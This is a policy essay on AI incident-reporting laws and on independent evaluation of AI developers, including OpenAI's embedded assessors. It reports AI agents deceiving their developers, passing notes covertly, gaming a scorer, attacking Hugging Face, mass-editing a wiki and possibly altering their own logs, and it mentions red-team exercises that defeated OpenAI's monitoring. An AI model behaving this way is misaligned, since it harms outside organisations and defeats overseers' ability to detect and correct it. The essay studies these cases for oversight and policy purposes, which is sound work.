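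Reporting deadlines start only when somebody notices the incident. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. This is a kind of monitoring duty, but each company writes its own standard. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer specify the alternative schedule, while New York's office has to agree to it.

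These summaries resemble the regular statements that would make a company's silence harder to excuse in the formal models. But a developer doesn't have to say in them that it looked for incidents and found none.

### What a regulator can do with a report

The reporting form in California and New York has four parts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report, but SB 53 doesn't expressly let it demand logs or question staff. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, and documents may emerge in the lawsuit. Before suing OpenAI, the attorney general demanded documents from the company but, according to the state, received only a letter about events already disclosed.

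The RAISE Act lets New York's office consider making rules that require further information after a critical safety incident. Under such rules, the office could ask for a follow-up report with selected logs. Large developers pay the office's running costs, and the department sets each developer's share.

Neither act requires developers to preserve the logs of an incident. The closest provision lets developers remove trade secrets and some other sensitive material from the safety documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original text for five years. As in the Microsoft investigation, a power to demand records would not recover logs that a company hadn't kept.

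A developer that learns more after filing its report "may" send an amended one, so neither law expressly requires it to correct a mistake. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer made a mistake like Microsoft's and later realised that it lacked evidence for what it had published, the exception might protect the original statement, but repeating the statement after that would be harder to defend.

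Members of the public can also report incidents. DseWiki's moderator could have reported the incident to California in June, but would have struggled to explain why it qualified, because that depended on whether the agents were deceiving a developer the moderator hadn't identified. The office may review reports from the public but doesn't have to.

### Secrecy and penalties

California and New York exempt developers' reports from their public-records laws. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. New York will do so from 2028, under the section of its law published as the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). Developers should report more if their reports are secret, because they have less reason to fear losing customers, but journalists, researchers and rival developers will learn little from any one case. Neither act requires a developer to tell an organisation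 that the developer's agents entered its systems, though other laws may.

A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face these fines. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.2% of that for one violation in California.

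The expected loss from being caught gives a violator a reason to report itself, but these fines add little to that loss. Neither act promises a company leniency for reporting its own failings, and New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who brings the penalty cases. A company's main reasons to report must therefore be the secrecy of the reports and the damage it would suffer if the incident came out some other way.

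### Employees who go outside the company

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for disclosing what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, send monthly updates to each person who used it, and share the disclosures every quarter with directors, except any director the employee has accused.

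SB 53's whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include outside nonprofits such as METR. A safety researcher says OpenAI dismissed him over his contacts with METR. If it did, this part of SB 53 might not have protected him, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to AI employees.

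### Annual audits in Illinois

The enrolled bill from the Illinois General Assembly uses the same four-part definition. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one template, so all three now have any gap found in California's definition.

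Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first such requirement in US law. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

These are compliance audits, which are good for checking whether a company followed its own procedures but may be less good for checking whether it judged an incident correctly. At OpenAI, responders investigated the June 27 alert but misunderstood it. An auditor could have confirmed that they followed every procedure and still missed the mistake.

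An auditor could learn more by taking a random sample of internal alerts, including those that staff had dismissed, and having a second team reclassify them. This would also help with unreported incidents, which a regulator who sees only submitted reports can't count. But compulsory audits can still be dishonest, as Gujarat's pollution audits were. A statute can require an "independent third party" without specifying who chooses, pays and checks the auditors.

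### The European rules

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition mostly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, must report an infrastructure failure within two days, a death within ten and anything else within 15. The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for those systems until December 2027 and August 2028, so for now the rules on general-purpose models matter more to companies like OpenAI.

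Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which adds fixed deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI signed the code. But the deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that a wiki full of agents "fits neither category cleanly".

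Whether OpenAI had a reporting deadline under the code could depend on whether the wiki case was a security incident, which is disputed. The Act also exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, so a company whose agents were running on an unreleased model has another argument that it didn't have to report. The Commission did receive a report about the wiki, so a company may report a case even when its duty to report is unclear.

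The EU differs most from the American states in its power to follow up. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information, and it can evaluate the model. It could therefore ask OpenAI when its leaders first heard of the wiki, which outsiders haven't been able to establish.

### Voluntary promises and proposed bills

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on what they called "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a signatory that hid an incident from its auditor would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

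Two Californian bills from 2025 concerned AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some protection in injury lawsuits. If developers could choose among certifiers, the most lenient might attract the most business. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the state take complaints about them. Public complaints would help most when outsiders can see an auditor's mistakes.

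Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on November 18 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the bill would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to examine significant cyber incidents, identify their causes and recommend changes. The board would open a review only if a majority of its members voted to, and it would follow rules on membership, conflicts of interest and access to information.

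The board would have no power to regulate or punish anyone, and its reviews wouldn't assign civil or criminal liability. The NTSB has similar limits, and people may talk more freely to an investigator who isn't deciding whom to blame. But the NTSB can subpoena records. Without a way to compel evidence, the new board would depend on companies' goodwill, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did, so its rules on access to information matter more than its lack of enforcement power.

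A board created by statute would be harder to shut down than that one was. But a board inside CISA might have to judge CISA's own work, since the agency often helps respond to major intrusions. Because the bill focuses on cyber incidents, the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified for review, but the wiki case might not have.

A companion bill would require federal agencies to identify and monitor AI agents on their networks. This monitoring could give investigators a second record, like Hugging Face's own logs, that no developer controls.

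### The bill that Anthropic proposed

Anthropic has proposed a federal law, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which draws on reporting by Politico. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would decide whether a model met those conditions. Only the department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington, D.C., could order a halt.

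The proposal's thresholds are close to those in SB 53, although Truthout calls the proposal lax. They also determine when a company's product can be shut down, and a high threshold is easier to defend for a shutdown than for a reporting requirement. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, found binding requirements on stopping a system in only seven of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed. He notes that American state AI statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but give no one the power to halt a system.

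Anthropic had a direct interest in the subject. In June 2026 the government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a clear statutory process. A bill that limits who can halt a model, and on what grounds, would protect Anthropic from another sudden order. Such a bill might also be good policy, since the government could misuse a vague power against any developer.

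Truthout says developers might also pay the evaluators' salaries, which it sees as a conflict of interest. The conflict would be more serious if developers could choose, replace or reward individual evaluators. Anthropic's reply, that the bill contained sensible policies it had advocated since June, doesn't address this concern.

### Serious harm only, or near misses too?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the state's governor before SB 53 passed, recommended a system for reporting adverse events. It notes that monitoring systems in other fields collect near misses and equipment malfunctions as well as injuries, and argues that such a system can reveal harms that regulators didn't think to specify in advance. SB 53 cites the report with approval, but its definition of a reportable incident requires an injury, a catastrophe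 or a dangerous deception.

Some researchers want developers to report every incident and near miss. Sidhu and colleagues summarise two of their arguments. The first is that other high-risk industries track near misses systematically because these expose hazards before anyone gets hurt, and AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The second is that some harms look trivial individually but are serious in total. An episode from 2026 supports the first argument. OpenAI's agents were passing notes through a software service in May, six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. If every developer had been reporting such behaviour, a regulator might have recognised a pattern that OpenAI's incident leaders missed.

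The main objection to a wider rule is the staff time it would require. Suppose it produced 4,000 near-miss reports a year. Reading each for half an hour would take 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time employee's work. If one report in ten needed two days of follow-up, that would add 6,400 hours, or the work of more than three employees. A state could afford this, but it would have to find people who understand AI agents well enough to choose the right 400 reports to follow up.

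Developers would bear more of the burden. Agents cheat and probe their surroundings so often in training that a loose definition of an incident could cover thousands of routine events, and staff who file reports all day may stop thinking about them. Bommasani and colleagues warn of reporting fatigue when companies have to report the same incident to several agencies. Companies may also choose to look less for incidents if they must report every one they find.

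A two-level rule would avoid some of this. Developers could report promptly whenever an agent affected outsiders or disabled a safeguard, and send short monthly summaries of the rest. The regulator could ask for full records on a random sample, so a company that left embarrassing cases out of its summaries would risk being caught.

Legislators would also have to decide whether repeated failures of the same kind count as one incident or many, a question Sidhu and colleagues raise. A developer could report the agents' 15,000 or so edits on DseWiki as one incident, one per agent, or 15,000. Unless the law settles this, two companies with identical records could report very different numbers of incidents, and the one that counted more carefully would look worse.

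## Safeguards on who evaluates a report

A law can make a company report an incident, but someone still has to decide whether the report is accurate and how serious the incident was. The traditional view is that the company shouldn't decide this, because no one should judge their own case.

### The argument behind the maxim

The maxim sounds self-evident, but applying it to a real case takes five premises:

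1. People tend to favour themselves when they judge a matter in which they have a stake.
2. Those who rely on the judgement can't fully detect or correct the bias.
3. Someone with less of a stake is available.
4. That person can understand the matter well enough to judge it.
5. Replacing the interested judge does more good than harm.

James Madison defended the first premise in *The Federalist*, writing that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". He thought bias was certain and dishonesty only likely. This fits the experiments in which people favoured their own side even when they were paid to be accurate. The coin-jar experiments support the second premise, because listeners who knew about an adviser's interest discounted the advice too little.

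Thomas Hobbes added that even if an interested party were perfectly fit to judge, fairness would require letting the other party judge too. If OpenAI may rule on whether its own safeguards were adequate, Hugging Face has an equal claim to rule on them.

Vermeule (2012), a professor at Harvard Law School, quotes both men in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* and then calls the maxim a "misleading half-truth". He points out that public institutions break it constantly. Many legislatures set their own members' pay and draw the districts that elect them. Government agencies write rules, prosecute people for breaking them and decide the cases. When someone asks a US Supreme Court justice to step aside for bias, that justice rules on the request, and nobody can review the ruling.

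Vermeule argues that a critic who finds a conflict of interest must still show that it is avoidable and that avoiding it would be better overall, though he doesn't defend all of these arrangements. Sometimes the third premise is false because everyone who could decide has a stake. American courts have a doctrine for such cases, which Bayer (2007) explains in *The Rule of Necessity* with a line from a 1976 judgment: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified."

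In other cases an impartial judge exists, but insisting on one would sacrifice too much. Vermeule lists several things that institutions may lose this way, including expertise, independence, and officials' motivation to act at all. An English case from 1610 illustrates the possible loss of expertise. A college of physicians had the power to punish people who practised medicine without a licence, and the court held that the college couldn't be both judge and party. But the physicians presumably understood medicine better than the court did.

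### Applying it to AI incidents

After an AI incident, the developer has the knowledge, the data and a motive to slant its account. Somebody with less of a stake is usually available, so developers can rarely claim that they have to evaluate the incident themselves. The main doubt is that outsiders may not understand the systems. But a developer can explain its systems and hand over its logs without also deciding what went wrong, as aircraft manufacturers do for the NTSB. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as a reason for inviting outsiders in, and even an honest company can have blind spots.

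Some of the developer's knowledge can't be passed on quickly, so in the first hours of an attack its staff have to decide for themselves what is happening and stop it. They may also search less eagerly for incidents if they know outsiders will take over every case they find. These are reasons to let the developer judge first, but not to give it the final judgement.

Vermeule thinks the hardest cases are those where the maxim that no one should judge their own case counts against every possible judge. A government may buy a developer's products, want its national industry to win, or have failed to regulate it. Federal agencies were both victims and judges of the intrusion into Microsoft's email service. When every available judge has a stake, it makes sense to divide the work so that no single party controls all of it.

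### Who chooses the evaluator

A developer that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, which gives evaluators who want the work a reason to be lenient. Assigning evaluators at random from an approved list would prevent this. The Gujarat audits are the best evidence that random assignment could help, although it was only one of several changes there. However, very few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, and random assignment might produce an evaluator that lacks the skills for a particular incident.

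Developers can also object that an outside evaluator would see unreleased models and unrepaired security flaws. This concern is fair because evaluators get attacked too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A reasonable compromise would let a developer reject an evaluator on security grounds if it gave its reasons to whoever keeps the list.

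If a public body keeps the list, politicians may interfere. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the whole Cyber Safety Review Board in the middle of an investigation. A board created by statute, such as the one members of Congress proposed in November, would be harder to abolish, but a government could still cut its budget or appoint friendly members. Fixed terms and a cap on members from one party, both of which the NTSB has, reduce this risk but do not remove it.

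### Who pays

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has to worry about losing the next contract. METR avoids this by taking no payment from developers. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so at least one evaluator can raise money from other sources. But donors have interests too. If they give because they fear AI, an evaluator may worry that reassuring findings will disappoint them.

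Paying evaluators from a central fund, financed by a levy on all large developers, would depend less on any one party's goodwill. New York will charge large developers for the running costs of its AI office. The main objection is that an evaluator with a guaranteed income has less reason to work hard. The Gujarat researchers addressed this by paying more for accurate readings, but that works only where someone can check the evaluator's answer.

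An evaluator that refuses fees still isn't independent if it needs the developer's permission to return. METR's investigators acknowledged in August that worry about losing access had affected some of their editorial decisions. A right of access that the developer can't withdraw would solve this, but only a law or a long contract can provide one.

### Who sets the scope

A developer can control even an honest evaluator by choosing which questions the evaluator investigates. For example, the August investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

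In a July 28 proposal, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises, METR had set out the questions it thought such an investigation should answer. Some were about the behaviour, such as which safeguards were running, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Others were about causes, such as whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with that.

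To answer them, METR wanted investigators to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It also wanted them to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would also run ablations, retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. For example, if agents still attacked the scorer after OpenAI had removed every task that rewarded cheating, the cause would probably be something else.

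The objection is that an investigation may be too slow. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while other companies may need a warning within days. It suggested that narrower first investigations could establish the basic facts. An agreement could therefore set a short deadline for a few fixed questions and let the evaluator choose the rest, so that the developer's deadline doesn't permanently limit the investigation's scope.

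### What records the developer must keep and hand over

An evaluator can't assess records that a developer no longer has. Investigators could not establish how hackers obtained Microsoft's key because logs were missing, even though the company cooperated. Requiring developers to keep AI agents' records for a year or two would prevent this, but they would need more storage and would hold sensitive data for longer.

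Agents add a difficulty because they may alter the records. On October 6, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems. With little effort, companies could also send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's logs. This is a short code computed from the logs, and it changes if anyone edits them. The outside body would learn nothing about the contents, but an evaluator could later use the fingerprint to check whether the logs had been changed. This wouldn't help if an agent had falsified an entry before the company took the fingerprint.

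Developers object to handing over records mainly because they want to keep them secret, and this concern is often genuine. Transcripts can contain customers' data or show competitors how a model was trained. Evaluators can address much of this concern by working on the developer's premises and computers. The developer should still have to list what it withheld and why, because an evaluator can't ask for a file it doesn't know exists.

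### Who may redact

A developer that reviews a report before publication can remove embarrassing information and give the same reason it would give for removing secrets. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. The terms for the Hugging Face investigation two months later were better, since OpenAI could remove only non-public information.

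An evaluator free to publish anything could expose trade secrets or reveal an unfixed flaw to attackers. OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay is reasonable if it has an end date. Otherwise, a developer could postpone an unwelcome report by repairing the problem slowly.

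It would be safer for someone other than the developer to review the disputed passages. A regulator or a retired judge could read the full text and decide whether each cut protected a real secret. This takes time and lets one more person see the material, but it would have settled for readers of the August report how much the missing quotations mattered.

### Who must step aside

Recusal rules stop people from evaluating a company they own shares in or may soon work for. These rules are hard to apply in AI safety because the field is small and many of its experts have worked for, with or against a developer. Excluding all of them would leave evaluators who don't know what to look for.

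Conflicts differ in strength, so the rule of necessity doesn't justify ignoring all of them in such a field. Someone who left a developer five years ago has a weaker conflict than someone negotiating for a job there. Evaluators can publish their interests, but the coin-jar experiments are a reason not to rely on disclosure alone. Evaluators can also keep people with the largest interests off the team and require a cool-off period, a minimum wait before a person moves between an evaluator and a company it has assessed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

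### Whether a second team repeats the work

A second team can catch both invented results and honest mistakes, and evaluators who expect a second team to check their work have more reason to be careful. Mother Jones, an American investigative magazine, reported that Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the August report, wrote afterward that analysis by AI agents was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

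A second team can often detect the first team's mistakes by rereading a random sample. Suppose the first team wrongly cleared 5% of 1,300 transcripts. If the second team reread 100 of them at random and recognised any mistakes it saw, it would almost certainly find at least one. If the first team had wrongly cleared only 1%, the chance would be about 65%.

The main objection to having a second team check the transcripts is the time it would take. If a long transcript takes 100 hours to read, 100 of them would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. The second team could save most of that time by checking only the passages behind the most important conclusions, but it should also check some others at random, because the first team may have overlooked passages that mattered.

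### Protected reporting in aviation

None of these safeguards helps with an incident that nobody reports. American aviation has a scheme to encourage people to report their own mistakes. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

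The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but the agency could also suspend pilots' licences, so pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to it. NASA took over the reports the following year as a neutral party that knew aviation and had no power to punish pilots. The FAA still funds the programme, which is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts may call the reporter for more detail. They then return the strip of the form with the reporter's name, remove other identifying details and add the account to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, they alert whoever can fix it.

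The legal protection has two parts. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, for instance from radar. It can then record that the pilot broke a rule, but under its Advisory Circular 00-46 it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot:

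- sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it;
- broke the rule inadvertently;
- did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence;
- has had no violation on record with the FAA in the previous five years.

A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake and reports it to NASA the next day keeps flying, but one who enters it on purpose gets no protection. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department without removing the reporter's name.

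NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The number of reports shows that people are willing to use the system, but it doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented. NASA also warns against using the reports to estimate how often a problem occurs, because they are voluntary and mostly unverified.

Airlines and manufacturers have a separate scheme, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. A company can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA about an inadvertent violation before the FAA finds out, stops the violation immediately and agrees to a lasting fix. The report goes to the FAA under the company's name, which makes sense because someone with authority has to check that the company carried out the fix.

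AI developers could copy both schemes, but the individual one would need changes. Pilots mainly fear the FAA, which can promise not to punish them, whereas AI engineers mainly fear their employers, and a regulator's promise doesn't bind employers unless the law says so. Anonymity would also be weaker, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few large AI developers. A description of an unusual incident might identify the company and even the team.

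Companies may fear losing customers more than being fined, so secrecy would give them a stronger incentive to report than leniency would. But the people harmed by their agents might then never find out. A fairer arrangement would protect a company's report only if the company had told those affected and preserved the logs. It should also exclude a company that reports after a victim has gone public, as OpenAI did in July.

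### Employees and outside researchers

Employees can tell an evaluator which questions to ask. For example, OpenAI's researchers told the August investigators about the earlier message boards. An employer that chooses which employees an evaluator meets can keep the evaluator from hearing such hints.

Unrestricted conversations have drawbacks. An employee may be mistaken, hold a grudge or reveal a secret that has nothing to do with safety. Staff may also write less freely to one another if they expect outsiders to read their messages. An evaluator can limit these problems by treating what employees say as a lead to check against records, and by keeping names out of its report. But staff also need a clear rule on whom they may contact and what they may share, as the dismissals at OpenAI showed.

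Researchers outside the company are independent in a different way, because the developer didn't choose them and can't edit what they publish. They found the activity on the German wiki and on the Education Department's website, though they had only public traces to study. Discoveries also bring them attention and funding, so they have some reason to exaggerate how serious a find is.

In the software industry, researchers who find a flaw have long told the company privately and set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they may publish. AI developers could promise to reply by a fixed date and not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith work. Ninety days would be far too long if the report concerned an agent still active on someone else's website.

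### The September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would host embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Nine days later, the AI governance research group GovAI published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which describes the pledges as offering "employee-like access" to systems, staff and documents. The paper recommends that the assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that they have a clear way to escalate disputes.

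Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, also argued that external evaluators should have the same access as employees in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its release, and Apollo pointed out that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. The argument is sound, although Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

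In October, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposed three kinds of assessment. The first would analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training might be hiding worse behaviour. The second would test whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, and the third would measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

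### What OpenAI's assessors got

On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally. The table shows which safeguards their terms include. "Yes" means the safeguard is in place, "partly" means OpenAI's control has stated limits, and "no" means OpenAI decides or the safeguard is absent. A question mark means the answer isn't in the accounts cited here.

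| Safeguard | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than OpenAI chose the assessor | No | No | No | No |
| The assessor takes no fee from OpenAI | Yes, by general policy | ? | Yes | ? |
| The assessor sets the scope | Partly: sets priorities within one training run | Partly: four agreed claims | Partly: can ask for more, but OpenAI decides | ? |
| OpenAI must hand over records | Partly: those of the chosen run | Partly: may refuse on stated grounds | Partly: refusals become public | ? |
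| Limits on redaction | ? | Partly: not just because a finding is unfavourable | Partly: but no results on internal-only models | ? |
| Someone other than OpenAI decides who must step aside | ? | ? | No: OpenAI screens staff | ? |
| A second team repeats the work | No | No | No | No |

The best terms let evaluators disclose the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and that it may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of the work. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what its staff asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions. Readers will then at least know if OpenAI refuses a request for an important set of logs.

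Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full, unredacted findings. The committee is a useful check because it can read what the public can't. But it is part of OpenAI's governance, and OpenAI's critics may reasonably want an outside reader.

Two other terms would have seriously weakened the August report on the Hugging Face attack. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and such a model ran about 95% of the agents in that attack. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The August investigators' footnote about message boards in May came from such conversations. Apollo is allowed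 to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers can learn that information is missing but not what it is. The rule does keep office rumours out of published reports.

Employees also can't use Apollo as a confidential channel. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio. An engineer who believes that a manager hid an incident is unlikely to tell Apollo under that rule. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

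Goodfire is the least like an independent evaluator. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make models safer, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. OpenAI may bid again, and a rule on when evaluators must step aside should cover that kind of interest, even though the refusal could suggest that Goodfire values its independence. Apollo has a different interest, because it promotes a monitoring product called Watcher on its website and could gain customers if its findings made people worry about agents.

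### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

The clearest evidence that it hasn't yet done so comes from Transluce, an assessor, which wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce had little reason to understate its access, and it had just agreed to work with OpenAI again in early 2027. Sydney Von Arx, whose nonprofit helped uncover the wiki case, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees.

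Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, which also falls short of the continuous assessment GovAI recommended. METR's assessment covers one training run. METR had proposed studying incidents across a company, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment was narrower. The scope of a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had not yet been agreed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

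The three dismissed safety researchers also criticised the terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked why they needed to, when Altman had already promised much more. He has a personal quarrel with the company, but the published terms support his complaint.

Mother Jones made the harshest case, arguing that in a truly independent investigation OpenAI wouldn't have the final say over much of what outsiders examined. The magazine disclosed that its parent, the Center for Investigative Reporting, is suing OpenAI over copyright, and that OpenAI denies the allegations. Readers can check most of the magazine's claims against the assessors' own announcements, but it was selective in at least one place. It reported that OpenAI could withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty,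 security or intellectual property, but left out OpenAI's promise not to withhold information merely for being unfavourable, which appears in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

OpenAI says in its defence that this is a first phase and that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet. It told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it said that the work supported its commitments under the White House accord. Altman's pledge went further than the accord, and Mowshowitz took the company's silence about the pledge as a sign of retreat.

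Even limited access can produce findings that a company wouldn't have reached alone. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses, as had a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's new scope extremely narrow but thought the collaborations reasonable if they led to broader ones.

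The assessors' first reports will show how OpenAI uses its right to redact, and the follow-up with Transluce in 2027 will show whether access grows. The two restrictions that matter most for incident reports are those on publishing findings about internal models and on speaking privately to any employee who approaches the assessors. OpenAI could lift both without giving anyone a copy of its code.
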